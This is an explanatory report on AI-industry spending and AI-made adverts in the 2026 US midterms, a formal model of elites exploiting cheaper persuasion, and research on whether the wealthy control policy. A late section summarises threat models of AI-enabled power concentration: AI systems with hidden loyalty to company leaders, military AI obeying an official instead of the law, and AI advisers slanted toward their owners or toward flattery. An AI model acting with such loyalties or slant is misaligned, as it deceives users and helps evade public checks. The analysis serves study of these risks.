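Small groups could get attention with AI-made adverts. Front Line Action, a committee friendly to the Republican senator Ted Cruz, had spent about $92,000 against Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, when IBTimes UK described its advert. The advert showed El-Sayed laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". International news agencies reported on it, which gave the group free publicity, although much of the coverage was about the fabrication.

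### Whether the AI-made adverts won votes

After the election, some strategists explained why they thought the adverts had made little difference. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, told NHPR that many of the adverts were too absurd to persuade anyone, and that true stories told by real people work better. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, couldn't remember a single AI advert from the campaign, but thought they were useful for reinforcing a message. A viewer in Dallas remembered only that the adverts he saw were obviously fake. These accounts don't measure persuasion, because people can forget an advert and keep the impression it left.

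It is hard to tell from the results whether AI adverts affected the vote. Republicans or their allies used AI to depict the Democrats Kathy Hochul in New York, Jon Ossoff in Georgia, James Talarico in Texas and Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin, and all four Democrats won. But Democrats did well across the country, including in races where nobody used AI. In Texas, supporters of the Republican Ken Paxton had earlier used AI to show his primary opponent, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. Paxton won that primary but lost the general election to Talarico after more AI adverts, so his primary win is weak evidence that such adverts work.

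A fair test would compare the persuasive effects of two versions of the same script, one made with AI and one filmed with actors. Political adverts usually have small effects, so an AI advert could be just as persuasive as a filmed one and still have no detectable effect on an election.

AI-made adverts may also have effects that wouldn't show up in a vote count. Ridout worries that candidates will spend their time denying things they never said, and that voters will stop believing anything. In a poll of 1,000 registered voters cited by IBTimes UK, 43 per cent said they had believed something in a political advert was real before learning that AI had made it. That doesn't show that the adverts changed their votes, and people who never found out that AI had made what they saw couldn't report it.

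### The committees and their donors

The biggest committees in the fight over AI policy, Leading the Future and Public First, were networks of super PACs and related groups. Leading the Future wants light national rules that would override state laws, while Public First wants stricter rules. Both consist largely of people who make or invest in AI, so their dispute is as much within the industry as between the industry and its critics.

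The political network Leading the Future launched in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes its funding, drawing on campaign finance filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and The Intercept's analysis of them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. The network says it raised $125 million that year, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. The network also has a Democratic arm called Think Big, a Republican arm called American Mission, and a non-profit, Build American AI, that can pay for adverts about issues without naming its donors.

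On the other side, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei also gave money to the network. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June to oppose candidates with industry support.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the two networks' totals after the election.

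| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | at least $54 million | over $63 million, by its own figures |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

The side that wanted more regulation therefore spent at least as much as the side that wanted less. Leading the Future appears to have spent less than half of the $125 million it said it had raised. It may be saving some of the rest for 2028, when it intends to spend again, and the spending total may leave out issue adverts it doesn't have to report.

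Others spent far more, including the crypto industry's super PAC ($166 million) and Musk (more than $445 million). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) puts Andreessen's and Horowitz's combined political giving at $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Not all of this is AI money, because Musk and the two investors were very rich before the AI boom and care about much besides AI rules. The networks' own spending, about $117 million, is better evidence of what people will pay to influence AI policy. It equals 1 per cent of the projected cost of the midterms.

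### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI that the governor signed in December 2025. He became Leading the Future's first major target when he ran for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported that by the spring of 2026 the network had promised to spend millions to keep him out of Congress. Think Big spent about $8 million against him. In June he lost the Democratic primary and blamed AI "oligarchs".

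This is the industry's best-known success, even though Public First spent $15 million to help Bores, nearly twice as much as Think Big spent to stop him. If money had decided the race, and each dollar had bought the same influence, the spending should have helped him overall. Attacks may work better than praise, or the other candidates may have had more money or been more popular. Bores might also have lost by more without the help. The race doesn't show which of these explanations is true.

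A committee can gain from a defeat it didn't cause if other politicians believe it did. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, argued that Leading the Future wanted to scare legislators away from AI safety altogether, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. To test that, researchers would have to check whether state legislators elsewhere dropped or weakened AI bills after June more often than similar bills on other subjects.

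The victory had drawbacks as well. It mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees. Employees can thus constrain a rich donor who also runs a company in a way that campaign law doesn't. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give again.

### Wins, losses and what caused them

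Leading the Future's record of 41 wins from 48 candidates is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed candidates who were already strong. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* lists among the group's early choices a front-runner for a Senate nomination in Oklahoma and candidates endorsed by the president in Louisiana and Montana. Hypothetically, if 40 of the 48 had a 95 per cent chance of winning without the group's help and the other eight had an even chance, 42 would be expected to win without it.

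Backing likely winners makes money look effective, but committees also spend on candidates in trouble, which makes it look useless. Building the Future, a super PAC with close links to Leading the Future, joined the race in South Carolina only in the last weeks, as Senator Darline Graham's seat began to look unsafe. It and American Mission spent $4.8 million backing her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. The money came because she was at risk of losing, so her loss doesn't show that it had no effect.

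The network's record can also depend on whether primaries or general elections are counted. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana won Republican primaries with the network's support, then lost in November. Critics count them as failures, though the network got the nominees it wanted.

Both networks put most of their direct spending into primaries. The Intercept's analysis, which HR NEWS summarises, found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. The Intercept says they pulled back when they saw how unpopular AI and data centres had become. Leading the Future told TechCrunch that primaries are a better place to make a candidate known and shape their approach to AI. Both explanations could be true. Primary voters can't go by party and may know little about anyone on the ballot. Field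 experiments have found that campaigning has minimal effects in general elections, so a donor who wanted value for money might choose primaries even if AI were popular.

Counting wins would be a poor test even if the committees had chosen their candidates at random, because detecting a ten-point shift in the win rate would take about 400 races with the money and 400 without it, and the House of Representatives has only 435 seats. Vote shares carry more information. A committee could group neighbourhoods into similar pairs, randomly choose one of each pair to receive its letters and online adverts, and compare the votes afterwards. Outsiders could compare neighbours on either side of a television market border that runs through one district, since they choose between the same candidates but see different numbers of adverts.

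The largest sums at least show that money can't guarantee a result. Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, Miller and colleagues report, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. In Senate races nationally, Republicans had $267 million of advertising between 28 September and 11 October and Democrats had $196 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026). Democrats went on to do very well. They might have done even better without the Republican adverts, but this spending lead was too small to overcome whatever else was moving voters.

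Electing a candidate also doesn't guarantee the policy that donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. But the network may not need many loyal allies. Its spokesman pointed out to NDTV Profit that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and it is much easier to block a law than to pass one.

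### What the public thought of AI meanwhile

The industry's spending didn't visibly improve AI's reputation, if that was its aim. In a May Reuters/Ipsos poll, quoted in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 10 per cent of Americans said AI has a positive impact on society. In an autumn CNN poll, 71 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Truthout's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* reports that 85 per cent of people who lean Democratic and 63 per cent of those who lean Republican held this view. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

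These polls used different questions and samples, so they don't measure a change over the year. They also don't show what opinion would have been without the spending. Much of the spending went on making individual candidates known, which gives voters no particular reason to think better of AI. Public First was also paying to promote the opposite view on regulation, although local concerns explain much of the opposition to data centres, which Rogelberg puts at 70 per cent for a centre in one's own area.

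Polls also conflict on how much AI mattered to voters. In exit polling reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision, but in polls before the election, voters didn't rank AI high among their concerns. People tend to agree that a subject is important when a pollster names it, so the pre-election polls are probably the better guide to how many votes the issue changed.

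Even when a majority of 71 per cent wants more regulation, it may not become law. Those voters may choose their representatives on other issues, so a committee focused only on regulation can have more influence over it than they do. The 2026 results made that influence harder for the industry to exert, because dozens of Democrats won on platforms hostile to technology companies.

### Disclosure and the limits on spending rules

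No general federal law requires political adverts to disclose the use of AI. H.R. 9922, which would require a disclaimer, has not passed, and bills against knowingly spreading deceptive AI videos of federal candidates have stalled in committee. About 30 states have their own rules, ranging from required labels to restrictions on certain uses.

The state laws don't seem to have made labels more common. By Etzioni's reading of the Wesleyan data, reported by IBTimes UK, 29 per cent of AI-made adverts had a label in states with such laws and 32 per cent in states without them. The comparison is rough, since the laws cover different things and some leave out important candidates. Wisconsin's ban on deepfakes in political messages, for example, has a loophole for federal candidates, so when Rebecca Cooke demanded that her opponent, Congressman Derrick Van Orden, stop making AI videos of her, she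 could accuse him only of violating the spirit of the law. He later switched to using an animated duck with a voice much like hers.

A label can also comply with a rule but give viewers little information. In one of Paxton's videos of Talarico, the label stayed on screen for three seconds. Platforms' own requirements also differ. YouTube labels realistic AI content and requires campaigns to disclose synthetic people and events, while X leaves compliance to the advertiser. The same advert can therefore carry a warning on one site but not on another.

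The First Amendment restricts rules on the money itself. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that it protects spending on political speech. The Court allowed limits on gifts to candidates, because a large gift can be a bribe, but not on independent spending. *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended the right to spend independently to companies and unions. A federal appeals court then reasoned, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* (2010), that if independent spending doesn't corrupt candidates, neither do gifts to a group that only spends independently. That decision made super PACs possible. Congress can therefore limit what Brockman gives a candidate, but under these rulings it can't limit what he or Anthropic gives to a super PAC.

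Governments also can't give publicly funded candidates extra money when their opponents or outside groups spend more. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that did this. Public funding that doesn't depend on what rivals spend remains legal, but it would have to be very large to match a committee that can spend $8 million on one primary.

Disclosure rules have fared better in court. *Citizens United* upheld requirements that sponsors identify themselves and report their spending, which is why the main donors to Leading the Future are publicly known. The rules are weaker for non-profits such as Build American AI, so donors can give to them anonymously and viewers will see only the group's name.

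## A model of elites when persuasion becomes cheap

What donors bought in the midterms, at current prices, can't show what they would do if shifting public opinion became much cheaper. Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* uses a mathematical model to study that question. The model defines an elite as any actor that prefers certain policies and can pay to shift public support for them, such as a ruling party, a state or a group of donors. It represents AI only as a fall in the price of persuasion, so any other invention that lowered the price would have the same effect in the model.

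### What the elite wants and what it pays

The model has one issue and two possible policies. Suppose, for example, that a country must choose between a tariff on imported steel and free trade, and that a share *p* of the public supports the tariff. Under majority rule, the country adopts the tariff if *p* is above one half and free trade if *p* is below one half. If *p* is exactly one half, the elite chooses.

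In each period, the elite gains H if it gets the policy it wants and nothing if it gets the other. Which policy it wants depends on the state of the world, such as steel prices. It wants the tariff with probability π and free trade with probability 1 − π. It knows which policy it wants now but not which it will want next period.

The elite can pay to shift support, and the cost rises faster than the size of the shift, so the second ten points cost more than the first. In the numerical work Kunievsky uses

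cost = *k* × (shift)²

where *k* sets the general price of persuasion. Cheaper persuasion means a lower *k*.

In the last period there is no future to plan for. If most people already support what the elite wants, it does nothing. If they don't, the only move worth considering is to bring support to exactly one half, because going further costs more and gains nothing. The elite pays for that move if the cost is no more than H, so the largest shift worth paying for is

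√(H/*k*)

With H = 1, the elite's reach is 10 percentage points at *k* = 100, enough to overturn an opposing majority of up to 60 per cent. At *k* = 25 it is 20 points, enough to overturn a majority of up to 70 per cent, and at *k* = 4 it is 50 points, enough to overturn a majority of any size. Because of the square root, the price has to fall to a quarter of its old level for the elite's reach to double.

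### Why one elite prefers a divided public

When there is a next period, the elite also has to consider what it might want then. Suppose *k* is 25 and 70 per cent of people support the tariff. The elite wants the tariff too, so it already gets the policy it wants. But if it wants free trade next period, it will have to shift opinion by 20 points at a cost of 1, the full value of the policy to it.

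The elite can reduce that cost by shifting opinion part of the way now, because two small shifts cost less than one large one. If it is equally likely to want either policy next period, and values next period's gains at 90 per cent of today's, it does best by cutting support for the policy it currently favours from 70 per cent to about 64. This costs 0.10 now, and switching policies later would cost 0.48 instead of 1.

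Kunievsky proves that, over an unlimited number of periods, a single elite never gains by moving opinion away from an even split, and stays at an even split once it gets there. With half the public on each side, the elite can choose either policy in each period without spending anything on persuasion. Broad agreement is the worst position for the elite, even when the public agrees with its current views. If 95 per cent of people support the tariff and the elite later wants free trade, changing enough minds will be extremely expensive.

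Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull", but polarization here means only that the public is evenly divided on the issue, not that the two halves dislike each other. In Argyle's experiments, AI-written messages moderated some people's attitudes but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how they treated political opponents, which suggests that division and hostility can change separately. The elite's motive, not the technology, determines the direction of the pull. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found in two randomised trials with representative American samples that chatbots significantly reduced polarization.

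Lower costs speed up the move towards an even split in two ways. The elite can afford to overturn larger opposing majorities, which moves opinion straight to the middle each time. It also starts to reduce majorities that already agree with it, which it would have left alone at higher costs. In the example, the elite leaves the 70 per cent majority alone at *k* = 100 and starts to reduce it only when *k* falls below about 36.

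After that point, further price cuts don't make the elite move faster in this two-period example. It chooses 64 per cent at both *k* = 25 and *k* = 4, because the costs in both periods have fallen in proportion. Kunievsky proves more generally that cheaper persuasion leads to larger steps, but the proof holds the value of each future position fixed, and cheaper persuasion would change that value too. The numerical solutions are better evidence because they recalculate it. At *k* = 500, the elite mostly leaves public opinion alone unless it is already closely divided. At *k* = 10 and *k* = 1, the elite intervenes across a much wider range of starting opinion.

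This result depends on the elite being unsure what it will want later. If it were 90 per cent certain to want the tariff again, it would cut support only to about 68 per cent, and if it were completely certain, it would leave the majority alone. A group of billionaires who always want lower taxes on wealth would therefore have no reason to divide a public that agreed with them. AI could weaken the pull toward a divided public by helping elites forecast what they will want. But better forecasts can also strengthen the pull for a while, when an elite temporarily wants the policy it usually opposes and keeps opinion close to evenly split so that it is ready to change the policy back.

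### What a rival changes

Kunievsky then adds a second elite with opposite preferences. The two take turns in power, and only the one in power can shift opinion. Each knows that its successor will overturn any majority within reach, meaning within √(H/*k*) of one half.

This gives the elite in power a reason to build up a majority that is already on its side, which a single elite would never do. If support is just beyond the rival's reach, the rival doesn't try to change it. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock". The lock is only partial because it protects a policy, not the elite's future wishes. If the first elite locks in the tariff and later wants free trade, the lock helps its rival.

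A safe majority must be larger when persuasion is cheaper, because the rival can sway more people. Suppose 55 per cent of people support the tariff, the elite in power wants it too, and the odds and the value of the future are as before. If the elite does nothing, it gets its policy now and the rival gets its way next period, so doing nothing is worth 1. The table shows the value of building a safe majority, after costs.

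| *k* | Safe majority | Cost of reaching it from 55% | Value of building it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 25 | 70% | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The elite builds a safe majority at *k* = 100 and gives up at the lower prices. Cheaper persuasion makes a safe majority more expensive to build because the target is farther away. From an even split, a safe majority costs exactly H at any price, as long as one exists. A five-point head start saves a lot when the target is ten points from the middle, but much less when it is fifty points away.

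When the elite has a rival, cheaper persuasion can therefore push opinion in either direction. If the elite starts with a large majority, or is fairly sure that it will want the same policy again, it may respond to a moderate fall in price by building an even larger majority. Below *k* = 4 this no longer works, because the rival can overturn even a unanimous public.

Kunievsky solved a longer version of the game numerically, over 600 periods, with the price of persuasion, *k*, set at 100, 10 and 1. At the highest price, opinion doesn't change over wide ranges, and each elite may keep the public fairly united to hold off the other. At the lowest price, opinion converges on an even split. Neither elite can deter the other, so each prefers a public it can easily sway when its chance comes. Public opinion no longer stops either elite, and whichever holds office gets its policy.

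In Kunievsky's model, a single elite spends on persuasion until the public is evenly divided, then stops. Albrecht (2026), by contrast, uses a different model in *A Price Theory of Propaganda* and finds that politicians with a monopoly use more propaganda than those who face competition. If Kunievsky is right, measuring an elite's power by how much propaganda it puts out could miss the most complete kind of control.

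### What happens if opinions drift back

In the model, opinion stays where an elite puts it until somebody pays to move it again. But in the experiments on AI persuasion, about a third of the shift remained after about a month, and a period in the model is presumably closer in length to a term of office.

Elites have less reason to shift opinion in advance if the shift fades. If a third of any shift survived until the next period, the single elite with a friendly majority of 70 per cent would cut that majority by about three points instead of six. Fading would do more to weaken the strategy of locking in a majority. If an elite raised support from 55 to 60 per cent at *k* = 100, support would fall back to about 57 per cent by the time its rival took over, which is within the rival's reach. To have 60 per cent then, the elite would need to build 70 per cent now, at a cost of 2.25, more than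 twice what the policy is worth in a single period.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a paper on AI and online information, predicts that lasting, large-scale changes in opinion will remain difficult even if most people use AI. If so, the model's two results about the future, that elites wear down friendly majorities and that they build safe ones, are much weaker. The result for the last period still holds, because an elite facing a vote next week needs to shift opinion for only a week.

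### A price nobody has measured

Kunievsky chose the values of *k* to show how the model behaves and did not estimate them from data. At the earlier estimate of $100 per voter persuaded by adverts, persuading 10% of an electorate of 150 million would cost $1.5 billion. A *k* of 100 would then describe an elite that valued the policy at about that much.

Many industries stand to gain or lose more than that from a single law, so if the estimate held at that scale, they should be buying ten-point swings in opinion all the time, but they don't seem to be. Either persuasion becomes far more expensive after the first easy voters, or no ordinary sum can buy a large swing in national opinion on an important question.

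The results also depend on the shape of the cost curve. If every voter cost the same to persuade, splitting a shift into two steps would save nothing, and the elite would do better to wait until it needed the other policy. It would still stop at one half when it overturned an opposing majority, but it would no longer undermine a majority that agreed with it. In the formula, moving support from 95 to 96 per cent also costs as much as moving it from 50 to 51. If the last holdouts are the hardest to persuade, as seems likely, very large safe majorities are even less affordable than the table shows.

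### Citizens who learn and other sources of news

In Kunievsky's model, citizens never become more suspicious, however often elites try to influence them. Other models make the same simplification more openly. In *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), a government and its opponents both distort what people hear about the regime's strength, and people take what they hear at face value. The paper acknowledges that fully rational citizens would allow for each side's incentive to mislead, but notes that they would have to work out both sides' strategies to do so. It considers naive citizens the more realistic assumption. In the model, even modest propaganda can work on them.

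People would probably learn to partly discount persuasive messages. If they gave every message half the weight, an elite would have to send twice as many to get the same shift in opinion, and under the squared cost formula that shift would cost four times as much. A *k* of 25 would become 100, and the elite's reach would fall from 20 points to 10. Constant scepticism would make the effects smaller without changing the direction of any result. But if people grew more sceptical as AI persuasion spread, *k* might not fall at all, and the predictions about cheap persuasion would not apply.

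*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows that even sceptical users learn less from a slanted AI adviser than from an honest one. In its model, the adviser aims both to be accurate and to make its user feel good, so its answers lean towards what the user would like to believe. Sophisticated users expect this slant and filter it out, but they can't make up for answers that respond less to the facts. Users who underestimate the slant mistake flattery for information and become more extreme. The slant in this model comes from an aim to please, but the result probably also applies when it comes from an owner's politics. Users who allow for a known political bias would still be unable to recover information the adviser never gave them.

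Kunievsky also leaves out independent journalists and everyone else who could change people's minds, apart from the elite in power. In reality, events and reporting would keep moving opinion away from where an elite had put it. An elite that relied on an exact tie would need a margin for error, and a scandal could destroy a majority that looked safe. A strong press would therefore weaken both results.

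However, AI may also change the press. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) model news producers who earn their income from readers' visits, and readers who differ in how well they can tell true reports from false ones. They find that without adequate regulation, including content moderation and protection of intellectual property, the quality of information may decline, partly because AI and platforms threaten the producers' income. If so, AI could make persuasion easier in two ways, by making messages cheaper to produce and by weakening the news producers who would contradict them.

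People also learn from each other, and it isn't obvious whom that helps. *Authoritarian propaganda and social networks* models citizens who get their news from censored sources or through people they know. In this model, propaganda has the greatest effect when news hardly travels between citizens or travels almost perfectly, and less effect in between. So adding social networks to Kunievsky's model wouldn't simply raise or lower *k*.

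### One issue and a bare majority

The model covers a single yes-or-no question, which limits what "polarization" can mean. The public can be united or divided, but people can't hold moderate views, and those who disagree about the tariff can't agree about anything else. Real elites care about many issues and can trade one for another. A party might give up the tariff to keep a majority on tax, but the model can't represent that choice.

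The even split also comes from majority rule. If the country needed 60 per cent support to adopt the tariff and would otherwise have free trade, the elite would move opinion towards 60 per cent, the point from which either policy is cheapest to get. More generally, the model predicts that a single elite keeps opinion close to whatever threshold decides the outcome. If the elite can get a law passed without public support, for instance by lobbying on a subject that few voters follow, it has no reason to spend money on public opinion.

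### Unequal budgets and the fear of a single narrative

The most important assumption for the question of wealth is that both elites face the same costs and have the same amount at stake. Neither has a budget limit. The ratio that matters is H/*k*, the value of winning divided by the price of persuasion. A richer elite might have a lower *k* because it owns a platform, or a higher H because having more money makes it willing to pay more for the same policy.

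Suppose the rich elite has a *k* of 25 and the poor one a *k* of 100, with H = 1 for both. If each starts with a 55 per cent majority, the rich elite needs to reach only 60 per cent to be safe from the poor one, at a cost of 0.06. The poor elite needs to reach 70 per cent to be safe from the rich one, at a cost of 2.25. Only the rich elite can therefore make its majorities last. This result changes just one of Kunievsky's assumptions, and it is closer to what people fear about concentrated wealth than any of the published results.

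If prices then fall for both in the same proportion, the rich elite eventually loses this advantage. By the time the poor elite's *k* drops below 4, it can overturn any majority the rich elite builds. This supports the view that cheap AI reduces the advantage of wealth. But the poor elite can do this only if it is in power and can raise the money. It must be in power because the opposition can't persuade anyone in the model. These conditions don't fit a small campaign facing a billionaire.

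Models with fixed budgets and simultaneous campaigns would be a better test. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) cites work by Dhamal and colleagues in which two camps each decide how to split a limited budget between the early and late phases of a campaign. The paper itself tests competing AI campaigns with limited budgets in a simulated population whose members change their opinions through written conversation. *Multiagent Social Influence* (2025) allows any number of competing persuaders in a social network and finds that large influence budgets tend to stabilise opinion. This finding would fit a rich elite that defends an existing majority better than one that keeps the public evenly divided.

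Kunievsky's model doesn't predict that the rich would use AI to make everybody believe the same thing, which is a common worry about wealth. A single elite stops at one half, and two equal elites build large majorities only while persuasion is expensive enough for those majorities to last. Even the rich elite in the unequal example stops at 60 per cent, because the remaining 40 per cent can't affect the outcome. The elite may still get every policy it wants, so one group could firmly control a country with plenty of visible disagreement.

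But the model leaves out elites that want agreement for its own sake. Some owners may want people to share their beliefs, or to admire them, whether or not a law depends on it. Such an elite would keep benefiting from new converts after more than half the public agreed, and would keep paying for persuasion as long as the next convert was worth the cost. When Musk had Grok's answer on the greatest threat to Western civilisation changed, he seems to have wanted agreement more than a majority, since no legislature is likely to vote on that question.

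## From influence over information to concentration of power

Power is concentrated, in the sense meant here, when nobody can check the people in charge. This goes much further than influence over policy, because an elite that gets the policies it wants can still lose the next election. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes in some detail how AI could take a society from that kind of influence to concentrated power. Rose Hadshar, who wrote it and works at the research organisation Forethought, calls it an interim overview, not a consensus view, in a forum post, *New 80k problem profile*. People who share the worry disagree about whether to fear rule by one person or by a few thousand, whether the danger comes from deliberate plots or economic incentives, and whether the head of an AI company or a head of state is the greater threat.

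### Three routes that strengthen one another

In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize control of an existing institution. A coup normally needs many helpers, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems could replace those helpers if an official had military systems trained to obey him instead of the law, if a company built systems with a secret loyalty to its leaders, or if an attacker hacked into many systems at once.

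Economic forces could make a small group so rich that governments depend on it. Governments have a financial reason to look after citizens because citizens work and pay taxes. That reason would weaken if AI companies came to supply most government revenue. In the extreme case, one company or country would outgrow the rest of the world combined. That is a long way off. According to 80,000 Hours, Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, equal to about 0.6 per cent of world output.

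Epistemic interference is the erosion, deliberate or not, of people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate in their own interest.

Each route to concentrated power makes the others easier. Whoever seizes a government or a leading company can use it to get richer and to control information. Wealth buys political influence, which can be used to prepare a power grab, and a confused public is slower to resist either the influence or the grab.

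A small force can carry out a coup if the rest of the army stays out. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Other officers may stay out because they are afraid, think the public supports the plotters, or don't know what is happening until it is too late. False information could therefore decide whether a coup succeeds, even if it fooled only a few hundred people for one afternoon. The persuasion experiments described earlier can't show how likely that is, because they measured ordinary voters' opinions on ordinary issues.

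80,000 Hours also describes a fictional scenario in which the three routes combine. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029 and gets three of the nine seats on a council that directs all American AI development. When the president wants to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict collapse. Citizens ask their AI advisers, mostly built by the two merging firms, and hear that the merger serves the nation. In this story, control over information only protects the power Apex already has from its council seats and its role as supplier of the government's systems.

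### What epistemic interference consists of

80,000 Hours tentatively lists four things that could damage public understanding: secrecy, speed, biased AI advisers and persuasion campaigns.

People can't oppose a step they have never heard of, so those who take it in secret don't need to persuade them. AI companies and governments have reasons to hide what they are doing, especially if they are seeking power. Even honest ones may struggle to describe their systems' capabilities without revealing sensitive information.

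Events could move faster than people can follow. Those with the best AI systems and the most computing power might then be the only ones who understand the situation well enough to act on it, even if nobody intended that outcome.

Biased AI systems become more dangerous as people rely more on them to make sense of the world. A company might train its system to favour the company's interests, or training might have that effect without the company noticing. Grok's tendency to look up Musk's opinions, which xAI said it hadn't intended, is a small real example.

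80,000 Hours has in mind mainly targeted persuasion campaigns rather than mass advertising. Its example is an intensive effort to win over each member of Congress with personalised arguments, offers of money and superhuman AI help with re-election. Congress has only 535 voting members, so such a campaign would avoid the main expense of mass persuasion, which is reaching people. It would still compete with staff, party leaders and rival lobbyists for each member's attention.

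A billionaire with no stake in an AI company can pay for a persuasion campaign but can make little use of the other three methods. An AI company or a state could use all four. Cheaper content therefore adds least to the power of such billionaires, who are the most common subject of the original argument.

80,000 Hours says epistemic interference is the least studied of the three routes, and that it could contribute to extreme power concentration but probably wouldn't cause it alone. This is reasonable, because misinformed citizens can still vote, strike and sue until someone takes those powers away.

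### From wealth to policy and back

The five-step argument runs in a loop from wealth to information, opinion, policy, and back to wealth. The evidence described earlier supports the first part, since rich people buy channels, and AI conversations and feeds change some opinions. The rest depends on whether governments do what the public wants, which political scientists have debated for years.

The best-known study is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). It used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among Americans at the median income, whom they called average citizens, and among those at the 90th percentile, who stood in for economic elites. They also recorded how many powerful interest groups were for and against the change,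 and whether it happened within four years. The table shows how strongly each group's preferences predicted policy, where zero means no relationship.

| Group | Considered alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to have plenty of influence when the model includes only their preferences, but their estimated influence falls almost to zero once it also includes the preferences of elites and interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that ordinary people often get their way, but only because the affluent happen to want the same thing. Newspapers called this proof that America is an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page didn't use that word for their findings.

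Gilens and Page's study is the most famous evidence that the rich get their way on policy, and it implies that they can do so without winning the public debate. If legislators ignore the average citizen, the rich have little reason to spend money changing that citizen's mind, which is a problem for the five-step argument. The rich might still want to influence who wins elections, or to keep the public from noticing what is going on.

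### Why political scientists dispute the result

Middle-income and affluent Americans have very similar preferences on these questions, with a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. This makes it hard to tell which group policy follows. To test how misleading this could be, Bashir (2015) generated artificial data in which average citizens had more than half as much influence as elites, then ran a regression like the original one. More than 20 per cent of the time, the estimated influence of average citizens was essentially zero.

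Another approach is to look only at questions on which most of the rich and most of the middle disagree. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, used the same 1,779 questions and found that the two majorities agreed on 89.6 per cent of them, leaving 185 disagreements.

| | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich in favour, middle opposed | 107 | 40 | 67 |
| Middle in favour, rich opposed | 78 | 20 | 58 |

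The rich got their way 98 times (53 per cent) and the middle class 87 times (47 per cent), which is not statistically different from an even split. Bashir also reports 47 per cent for the middle class.

These totals make the middle look stronger than it was, because most proposals fail and the middle was more often the group that wanted no change in these disagreements. If 60 of the 185 proposals had been adopted at random, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, the reverse of what happened. Proposals that only the rich favoured passed 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for those that only the middle favoured. The rich therefore had an edge, but it fell far short of the total dominance that the 2014 result suggested.

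The same data offer a rough test of whether policy leads back to wealth. Branham and colleagues classified 91 of the rich's wins by ideology. The rich got 15 conservative policies adopted and 8 liberal ones, including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486. They also blocked 20 liberal policies and 11 conservative ones. The data showed no sign that they did especially well on economic questions. This is little evidence that policy leads back to wealth, but the count gives every win equal weight, and one change to the tax code can be worth more to a rich family than dozens of other laws.

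The newest challenge is to a method Gilens used in earlier work, which compared only proposals on which income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) shows that this can hide real influence. The table illustrates the problem with invented numbers.

| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
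|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 30% |
| The rich | 50% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 30% |

Whichever group likes the proposal more, another 20 points of support from the poor raises its chance of adoption by 10 points. But if an analyst pools all the proposals, with equal numbers of each kind, the average chance of adoption is 30 per cent whether 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the poor support them. The analyst would conclude that the poor had no influence, although their support made the same difference to each kind of proposal. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Enns found that the same method would also imply that American policy had ignored women, independents and Democrats.

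Enns argues that income groups' preferences are too similar for these data to show whether the groups have equal influence. When he treated the public as a whole, public opinion and business groups both predicted policy, to a similar degree. If he is right, public opinion is worth influencing, but these data don't show that the affluent control policy.

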